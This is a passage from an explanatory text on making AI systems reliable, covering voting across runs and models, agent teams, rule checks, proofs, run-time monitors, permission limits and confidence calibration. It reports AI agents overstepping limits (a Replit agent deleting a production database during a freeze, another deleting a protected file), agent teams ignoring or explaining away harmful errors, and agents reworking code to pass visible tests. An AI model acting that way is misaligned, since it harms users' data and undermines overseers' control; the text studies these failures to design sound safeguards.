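Three runs reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8% at three times the cost, and five runs reduce it to 0.9% at five times the cost.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when each run is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. If each independent run has a 40% chance of being right, a vote of three is right 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of the time, and a vote of five 31.7%. With enough runs, the vote is almost always wrong. If every run makes the same error, voting has no effect.

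When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a large vote with less than half the runs, as long as no wrong answer is more common. A right answer given on 40% of runs beats six wrong answers given on 10% each, but loses to one wrong answer given on 45%. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which may make voting less reliable.

Real work mixes all these cases. In the EarthRecord satellite test, at least two of Claude Opus 5.5's three runs were right on 203 of 226 questions (89.8%), while a single run averaged 88.8%. If its errors had all been random, voting would have raised accuracy to 96.5%. Claude Haiku 5.5, whose errors were more often random, would have gained about five points, from 62% to 67%.

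In self-consistency, a model reasons through a question from scratch several times, and the system returns the most common answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this method on 198 graduate-level science questions with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting over 64 runs lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

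Both results are possible because a large vote pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. On most questions, a wrong answer was the most common one, so voting eliminated the occasional right answer. But the models had little accuracy to lose on those questions, and they gained a lot on the few where the right answer was the most common by a small margin. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

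Bahuguna tested whether agreement among the first few runs shows which questions are safe to vote on. The method drew eight answers, accepted the most common one if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise continued to 64 answers. This saved about a third of the runs but didn't improve accuracy. Even on questions where at least three-quarters of all runs agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, on a test where guessing would score 25%.

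Stronger models make fewer errors, but when they are wrong, their repeated answers still often agree. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, altering each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the answer options. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors came with strong agreement across the altered versions. Of those errors, 78% were identical on every version. In 1,000 questions with 100 errors, 60 wrong answers would therefore have strong agreement. Even if all 900 right answers did too, 1 in 16 of the answers with strong agreement would be wrong.

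Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement among wrong answers comes from a model's stable preference for particular wrong answers. They simulated runs that drew independently from the model's usual mix of answers to each question. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong votes on multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced practically all of it. The runs were collected differently for GPT-4.1 and the open models, which may explain the difference. When a model has such a preference, an extra run is just another draw from a distribution that already favours the wrong answer.

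Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and test. Agreement can therefore help reviewers decide which answers to check first, but it isn't reliable enough to let any answer go unchecked.

Voting can also fail when models check work. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) asked models to grade worked solutions to simple equations, some of which took valid but unusual routes. On the set with unusual routes, a single run of GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.3% of the time, but a majority vote of seven runs did so only 32.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that voting reinforced a mistaken rule that unfamiliar steps are wrong.

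However, voting can't explain the whole drop. Whenever a seven-run majority is wrong, at most three of the seven votes are right, so the seven runs' average accuracy overall can't have been above about 61%. The seven runs used deliberate randomness and the single run did not, which may explain some of the difference. Voting did help another model, Qwen3-14B, after it was trained on unusual solutions, raising its success at finding the first faulty step from 45% to 82%.

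### Several models

Using different models helps with errors that only one of them makes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

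Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to these shared errors, but unequal skill probably contributed. The vote gave Command R, which was right on 57.7% of the questions, as much weight as Gemini. The vote still scored nearly ten points higher than the average model, which scored about 75%. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, but a poor one once testing has shown which is.

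At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is almost no evidence of what better ways of combining the answers could achieve. Several of the hardest questions also depended on a document the models had not received or on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and voting cannot supply that information.

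For safety, the most important figure is how often every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions with four panels of three models. On average, all three models in a panel chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. If three models each erred independently on 20% of questions and picked at random among three wrong options, that would happen on about 0.1% of questions.

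On average, the panels were slightly less accurate than their best members. Unanimous errors rose to 6.5% when the models received passages retrieved from a radiology reference site. In one panel, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.0% with the passages, but unanimous errors also rose, from 14 questions to 18. All three models read the same passages, which could have misled them together, though a difference of four questions may also be chance.

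Better evidence improved accuracy far more than voting did. When models received a short explanation that clinicians had written for each question, average accuracy across 34 models rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinicians knew the right answers, so this is an upper limit on what good reference material could do. Running the same model repeatedly changed average accuracy by less than one point in the eight models that Wind and colleagues tested this way.

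### Several programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separately written versions of a program run on the same input, and the majority output is used. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 students at two universities. Working separately, each student wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, mostly because of a few kinds of mistakes in geometry.

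In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-input run, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

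Both results can be explained from the published counts, which match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two other programs both failed on another 10. The table splits the mean number of failures using this assumption.

| Inputs | Single program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 inputs on which 18 programs failed | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |
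| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that occurred in only one program, because the other two programs in the group outvoted it. Most of these failures came from a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs. But voting removed only a sixth of the failures on inputs where several programs failed. The fault behind those failures was in 37.5% of the programs, and in 31% of the groups at least two of the three programs had it. Voting helped on these inputs only because a minority of the programs had the fault. If 60% had contained it, about 65% of the groups would have failed on those inputs.

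The shared fault was a mistake in geometry. Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie nearly in a line, it is far larger than the smallest one. The Rust programs failed only on the two conditions that use this calculation, and they shared 419 failing inputs, so this mistake appears to explain the whole cluster. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

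Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, but ambiguity seems to have caused few of them. The specification did not say whether to measure the angle inside a corner or outside it. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with a tolerance, so borderline cases came out differently. On the counts above, this can explain at most 10 of the 429 shared failures. Voting is also the wrong remedy for ambiguity, because agreement among most of the programs doesn't establish what the customer meant.

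Comparing several versions of a program may be more useful for testing before release than in operation. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but only a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. Developers who lack a reference program can run the versions on many random inputs and investigate every disagreement. This can expose faulty code and unclear requirements, and the finished system then needs only one corrected program.

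### Voting at every step

A small error at any step of a long task can ruin the result, so it may be better to vote on each step than on the final answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, a single attempt would almost certainly fail.

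Their system made a separate call to the model for each move, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, each move has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and the system has a 99.9% chance of completing every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. The system solved the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and a lead of three.

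The steps were unusually easy to compare and check. Each prompt contained the solution strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, so the model had nothing to plan or remember. Each step had one right answer in a fixed format, which let a program count matching votes. The researchers also knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the error rate beforehand on a sample of 10,000 steps. The model went through that sample in two separate runs, and no step was wrong in both.

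Some steps were still harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them, because such answers were more often wrong. When the researchers included these answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether many small model calls could be made reliable, and the result applies to other work only if that work breaks down into similarly small steps.

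Step voting fails if the model consistently gets even one step wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed this in *LEAD* with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a line. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. With voting on isolated moves, it solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. More votes make this worse. If the model has a 40% chance of choosing the right move, requiring a three-vote lead selects that move 23% of the time, and requiring a five-vote lead selects it only 12% of the time.

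Pushkin and Abbé's method uses disagreement to decide which moves need more work. If all the samples for a move agree, the system accepts the move without an extra check, even if it is wrong. Otherwise, it asks the model to work out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then uses those longer attempts to vote on the disputed move. A bad choice may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13.

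The hard moves mostly differed between models. A designer who finds one step that a model keeps failing could therefore send just that step to another model, which uses less compute than running both models on the whole task.

### Agents as colleagues

Companies also add agents to divide the work. If each agent looks after only its own part, nobody may be checking the whole, so the team may lack redundancy even though many agents contribute to the result.

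*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

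With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 points with Opus 4.6, and only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A good result from a model working alone, or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence about how a team will behave.

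The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the combined program, so they found fewer of its harmful errors. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. On the sepsis task, these differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In HSE's farm example, the people likewise all relied on one another to take care.

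The 84% figure warrants some caution. Another Claude model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts, and knowing how each run had turned out may have influenced its labels, even though it had to quote evidence. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, a fellow programmer or the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. A group chat narrowed the gap for some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one programmer safety lead, with responsibility for the combined program and permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back to the level of a single agent,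 and it worked on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

The safety lead restored testing and repair, while the document mainly made the agents' decisions more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, with an independent ethics lead instead of a safety lead. They studied only Claude models, so other models may need different arrangements. A team of agents should at least have one member that tests the finished work and has the authority to fix it.

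### When to vote, when to stop and when to save the money

A system that gets conflicting answers can follow the majority, or stop and pass the case to a person or another check. The table compares these options for a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy. In the last two columns, half of the model's errors are systematic.

| Rule | Wrong answers used, all errors random | Cases stopped, all errors random | Wrong answers used, half systematic | Cases stopped, half systematic |
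|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a single run | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Follow the majority of three | 2.8% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Stop unless two runs agree | 1% | 18% | 5.3% | 9% |
| Stop unless all three agree | 0.1% | 27% | 5.0% | 14% |

Following the majority makes sense when the errors are mostly random, the answers are easy to compare and an occasional wrong answer is tolerable, as in sorting incoming invoices by type. The benefit is easy to estimate beforehand from the repeated test runs, by drawing three recorded runs of each task at random and comparing the accuracy of their majority answer with that of a single run. If voting gains one point, as it did for Opus 5.5 on the satellite questions, tripling the bill is probably not worthwhile.

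Stopping on disagreement makes sense when an action is expensive or hard to undo, such as paying a large claim or deleting records, and someone has time to review the stopped cases. Two runs are a sensible start, since they catch most random errors and cost less than three. If the budget allows, the second answer should come from a different model, chosen by testing whether it catches the first one's errors. Agreement should never be the only condition for a dangerous action, because systematic errors pass every rule in the table.

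Running more copies is wasteful when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer in tests, or when every copy relies on the same outdated document or unclear instruction. More copies also add little once a panel's effective number of votes has levelled off. In these cases, the money is better spent on correcting the source material or adding a different kind of check.

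## Adding checks and fallbacks that are not language models

Suppose an AI customer-service agent misinterprets the returns policy and refunds the list price even when the customer paid a sale price. It makes this error on every run, and a second copy of the agent that reviews the refunds will probably approve them. A short program that compares each refund with the recorded payment will block every refund that exceeds what the customer paid.

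Proof checkers, program analysers and other conventional tools don't come from the training that produced the model, so, as Ghanem points out, they don't share its blind spots. But each detects only the kinds of fault its developers anticipated.

A language model acting as checker has some chance of missing any given error, while a fixed program either always catches it or never does. With a program as the checker, the escape rate (the share of cases that end in an undetected error) is the maker's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the program misses. If the maker errs on 10% of cases and the program catches 70% of those errors, the escape rate is 3%. Adding a second copy of the program would change nothing, but adding a different program that catches half of the remaining errors would reduce the rate to 1.5%.

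### Rules and limits on actions

The simplest such check is a program between the agent and the systems it acts on. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, such as an order number and an amount to refund, and the program carries it out only if it satisfies every rule, however persuasively the agent argues for it. Writing the same rules into the agent's instructions gives much weaker protection. Wang and colleagues' agent, for example, deleted a system file it had been told to leave alone.

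Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in their customer-service test. Rules can stop many of them. A program can check that the order belongs to this customer, that the refund doesn't exceed the payment and that nobody has already refunded the order. The program has to get these facts from the company's records, because if the agent supplies the wrong payment amount, the program could approve a wrong refund.

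A system that limits each action also needs a limit on the total. With a cap of $50 per refund and no daily cap, an agent that makes the same error 1,000 times can still lose $50,000.

Rules can't distinguish a photograph of a broken vase from one of a dirty vase, and they sometimes block correct work. Suppose an agent gets 1% of 10,000 refunds wrong, and the rules block 70% of the wrong refunds and 2% of the correct ones. They block 70 wrong refunds and 198 correct ones, so nearly three-quarters of the blocked refunds are correct. Staff who deal with the complaints will want to loosen the rules, so the false alarm rate deserves as much attention as the catch rate.

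### Tests and program analysers

When a model writes software, other programs can check the result. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Static analysers look for known kinds of mistake without running the code. Fuzzers run the code on huge numbers of generated inputs and detect crashes.

These tools miss bugs even after years of use. Google's OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects and has helped find thousands of bugs, but GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that serious vulnerabilities remain in projects enrolled for years.

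Logic bugs are especially hard for such tools to find. In a logic bug, the program breaks a rule about how it should behave, often one that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that this rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. The company tested four methods, all using Claude Mythos 5, on 21 known logic bugs in four open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results.

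| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to argue informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead where | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The symbolic execution tool confirmed only two of the 13 bugs that the model had found by reading the code. A test set of memory errors would have favoured the fuzzer. The model may also have remembered some of the bugs, since several Claude models could recall most of those disclosed by 2024 without seeing the code. Still, a team that replaced its model reviewers with conventional tools would probably miss many logic bugs. The right-hand column also shows how much a written rule helps, even when the reviewer is a language model.

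The scoring used a conventional check. The model had to submit an input meant to trigger the bug, and the bug counted as found only if the faulty and repaired versions of the program responded differently to that input. A designer can pair a model with a conventional check in this way wherever the model's claims are easy to test, because a false claim then wastes only some computing time.

Tests are much less useful as a final check when the agent can run them as it works. An agent that rewrites its code until every test passes will have fixed the errors the tests detect, so any remaining errors are ones the tests miss. Some tests should therefore stay hidden from the agent until it has finished the work.

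### Machine-checked proofs

A test covers only the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every input that meets its stated conditions. The prover writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks each step.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model invents a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. Unlike with tests, repeated attempts don't weaken the result, because a valid proof is valid no matter how many attempts failed before it. But the agent must not be able to change the statement it is proving.

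Proof checking also works on proofs too long for people to review. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, the proof was about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. Lean's kernel checked and accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The experiments with separately written missile programs are a reason for some caution about that claim, but a kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely.

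Formal proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team started from 239 existing fuzz tests, which each feed inputs into one part of a library. Claude proved that the compiled test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. In some cases, Claude had to repair bugs first.

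The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory, and they use a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover parts of the libraries that the 239 tests never reach. They also don't show that the output is right, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could still satisfy them.

Bugs also turn up in the software around a proof. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved its core correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip without being told that the code had been proved. More than 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the proved code. The runs did find a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a crash in the part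 of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proof. A buyer of "verified" software should ask which parts the proof covers and what it assumes.

### A simple controller that can take over

Proofs and tests mostly check software before anyone uses it. A machine that a large model steers also needs protection while it is moving. Control engineers developed a design for this in the 1990s, called Simplex, and aviation engineers use the broader term run-time assurance. The system combines a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified with a simple one that performs less well but has been thoroughly checked. A monitor selects which one controls the machine.

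Some US Air Force F-16 fighters use this idea to avoid flying into the ground. The pilot plays the role of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

To build such a system, engineers first express the safety limit as a number, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. They then work out the recoverable region, which is every combination of position, speed and so on from which the simple controller can still keep within the limit. The monitor goes through the same steps many times a second:

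1. Measure the current state of the system.
2. Calculate the worst state it could reach before the next check if the complex controller stays in charge.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable region, leave the complex controller in charge.
4. If it isn't, switch to the simple controller now.
5. Switch back only once the system is well inside the region, so that control doesn't flip back and forth.

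Suppose a large model is steering a warehouse cart towards a wall at 2 metres per second. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The cart can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², and its distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres. Before the next check, the cart could travel 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 2.1² / (2 × 2), or about 1.10 metres. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes when the measured distance falls to

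0.205 + 1.10 + 0.1 ≈ 1.41 metres

A monitor that intervened only when the wall was half a metre away would be too late, because the cart needs a metre to stop even from its present speed.

The calculation doesn't depend on why the model is heading for the wall, so it protects equally well against systematic errors, random errors and damaged weights. But it still needs accurate sensor data. If the model and the monitor both rely on a sensor that can't detect glass, neither will detect a glass wall.

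Most office tasks have no measurement comparable to the distance to the wall. For example, no instrument measures how close a contract summary is to misleading its reader. One wrong sentence can make a harmless summary harmful, without any gradual change that a monitor could detect first, and no simple program can take over and finish the summary.

A version of the design is possible for office work that has a running total. Suppose a purchasing agent has a daily budget of $10,000, has spent $9,400 and has $300 of orders awaiting confirmation. If it tries to spend another $500, the total could reach $10,200, so the program sends the order to a human buyer instead of placing it. This limits the possible loss, but it doesn't check whether the office needs what the agent orders.

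### Limiting the damage

Checks make harmful errors less frequent but don't eliminate them, so it also helps to limit the damage they can do. Such limits are often the only practical protection against the worst outcomes, because testing can't establish that those outcomes are rare enough. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent deletes a database in at most one run in a million would take about 3 million runs without a deletion, while removing its permission to delete databases takes a few minutes.

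In July 2025, during a publicised trial, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database, even though the user had declared a code freeze and the agent had been told to change nothing. According to Ghanem, the data was restored from a snapshot that the platform had stored. Replit's chief executive said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company then began separating development data from production data automatically, improved how it restores earlier versions and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

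Least permission, giving an agent only the access its task requires, would have stopped the deletion. If the agent's login had allowed it only to read the production database, the database would have rejected the command. An agent developing a program can work on a copy of the data. The table compares least permission with the other common limits.

| Limit | Effect in the Replit case | Where it falls short |
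|---|---|---|
| Least permission | The database rejects the deletion | Some tasks need the dangerous permission |
| Delay | The deletion waits, for example for a day, and the user can cancel it | Someone has to notice in time |
| Backup | The user restores the data afterwards, as happened here | Changes since the last backup disappear, and the agent must not have access to the backups |
| Undo | The user reverses the single command | Nobody can unsend an email or take back leaked data |

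The freeze was only an instruction. The platform could have enforced it by removing the agent's permission to write anything until the user lifted the freeze, which is roughly what the planning mode does.

Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An accountable person defines the set in advance and includes only actions that the organisation can reverse in an acceptable time. The agent takes these actions without waiting for approval, and someone audits them later. Any other action needs approval first, and if there isn't time to get it, the agent may not take the action. A support agent might be allowed to reset passwords and reschedule deliveries but have to ask before closing an account.

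How reversible an action is depends on its scale as well as its type. A clerk can correct one wrong address in a minute, but if an agent enters 50,000 wrong addresses, a week's parcels may go astray before anyone finishes correcting them. An envelope therefore needs to limit how many actions an agent can take in an hour or a day.

### Fallbacks and safe stops

A system needs a fallback for when its model is unavailable or its output is in doubt. For outages, the usual fallback is a model from a second provider. If each provider is down for about 44 hours a year, independent outages would overlap for about 13 minutes, but if both providers use the same data centre, its failures could raise the overlap to several hours.

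A second provider does little about silent failures, because nothing triggers the switch to it. The replacement model will also have different weaknesses and thresholds, so it needs its own tests and at least the same limits on its actions as the original model.

A simpler service is often a safer fallback than another model. It does less, but it fails in familiar ways. If an assistant that answers questions about company policy fails, employees can use an ordinary search page with links to the documents. If an agent that books appointments fails, people can use a web form.

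The last resort is to stop, which is safe only if the system can remain in the state it stops in. An agent that halts after taking money from one account but before adding it to another leaves the money missing from both. Databases avoid this with transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. Long agent tasks similarly need points where they can stop safely, and a halt should normally wait for the next one unless carrying on would do more harm.

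Stopping a vehicle in traffic can itself be dangerous. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that robotaxis in San Francisco repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles. A cyclist has also sued Waymo, claiming that one of its cars pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and that a passenger opened a door into her path. Stopping in a freeway lane is even more dangerous, because higher speeds make collisions more severe.

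On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

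These cars failed by continuing to drive, so the incidents don't directly show that stopping is dangerous. But they show why a single emergency rule isn't enough on a freeway, where a car may have workers ahead and fast traffic behind. Waymo had recalled its fleet in June after similar incidents. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which lists the cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as one possible cause. A car with hazards both ahead and behind needs a fallback that can still steer, find a gap and reach a shoulder or an exit.

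The restrictions avoid the problem because they apply before the journey begins. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the service continues on city streets, so passengers still get a ride, though it may be slower. Refusing a freeway trip at the kerb is much safer than abandoning one at full speed. Similarly, it is better for an agent with a known limit on task length to decline a contract that is too long than to stop halfway through it.

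Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July with changes meant to fix the problem, but by November they were driving into construction zones again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the California DMV will keep the freeway ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Operators of other systems could set themselves a similar condition, since a software change alone is weak evidence that a fault is fixed.

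### When the specification is wrong

All of these checks compare the work with a specification that a person or a model wrote. If the specification is wrong, the checks will approve incorrect work. In the refund example, a manager who had misread the returns policy the same way the agent did would have written a rule that approved every bad refund.

A specification can also be correct but too weak. One of the main theorems about lean-zip states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both left the data unchanged would also meet this requirement. Other proofs about the library cover more, but someone had to think to ask for them. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how a program should behave before anyone can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that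 will happen once people use it.

Experts make simple mistakes in specifications as well. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) examines an encryption library from Cryspen. One step in the encryption standard expands a compressed number, and zero should expand to zero. The working code was correct, but the formal specification had a wrong constant, copied from the function above, that made zero expand to 832 in one setting. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, so this is one side's account, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

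The proof comparing that code with the specification would have exposed the mismatch. The documentation listed that part of the library as verified, but the build system skipped the proof by default. Operators should therefore confirm that a check runs, for example by giving it work with a known fault. Running the proof would not have helped if the programmers had written their code from the faulty specification, because the two would have matched.

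Teams now often ask a language model to write the tests, rules and formal specifications too. This saves effort, but it can bring back the shared errors that a different kind of check was supposed to avoid. If one model misreads the returns policy and then writes both the refund agent's code and the rule that checks it, the rule will run without errors and approve the wrong amounts. Someone who knows the policy should read the rule and work out the right refund for a few real orders, including awkward ones like a sale item bought with a gift card, before looking at the program's answers.

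## Monitoring for wrong answers, failing runs and declining quality

Rules, tests and proofs catch errors that someone anticipated. Monitors check a working system for signs of trouble, including trouble that nobody wrote a rule for. They have to check single outputs for wrong answers, sequences of actions for failing runs, and results collected over weeks for declining quality.

### Doubtful answers

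A monitor for single answers scores each answer and sends those with low scores to a person or another check. The score that takes the least computation is stated confidence, found by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. Agreement, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, takes several times as much. A learned error detector is a small program trained on past answers that people have marked right or wrong. It may use the kind of request, the length of the answer and the probabilities the model gave its tokens, although providers of commercial models often withhold those probabilities.

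A confidence score can be poorly calibrated or poor at discrimination. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure calibration, a tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, which should get lower scores. Its usual measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

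A model can do badly on one and passably on the other. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, then attempt them. After the researchers removed faulty and already solved problems, 87 remained.

| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
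|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved nine problems, or 10.3%, although its average stated chance of success was 61.7%. Calibration was very poor, with an average gap of 51 percentage points. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems the model rated at 75% or higher included four of the nine it solved. With so few successes, the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

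Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. If answers given with 85% confidence turn out right 38% of the time, the system can relabel 85% as 38%. Relabelling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't repair poor discrimination.

Some models do better on more ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. It scored them with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers a confidence either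 near 25% or above 80%, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold.

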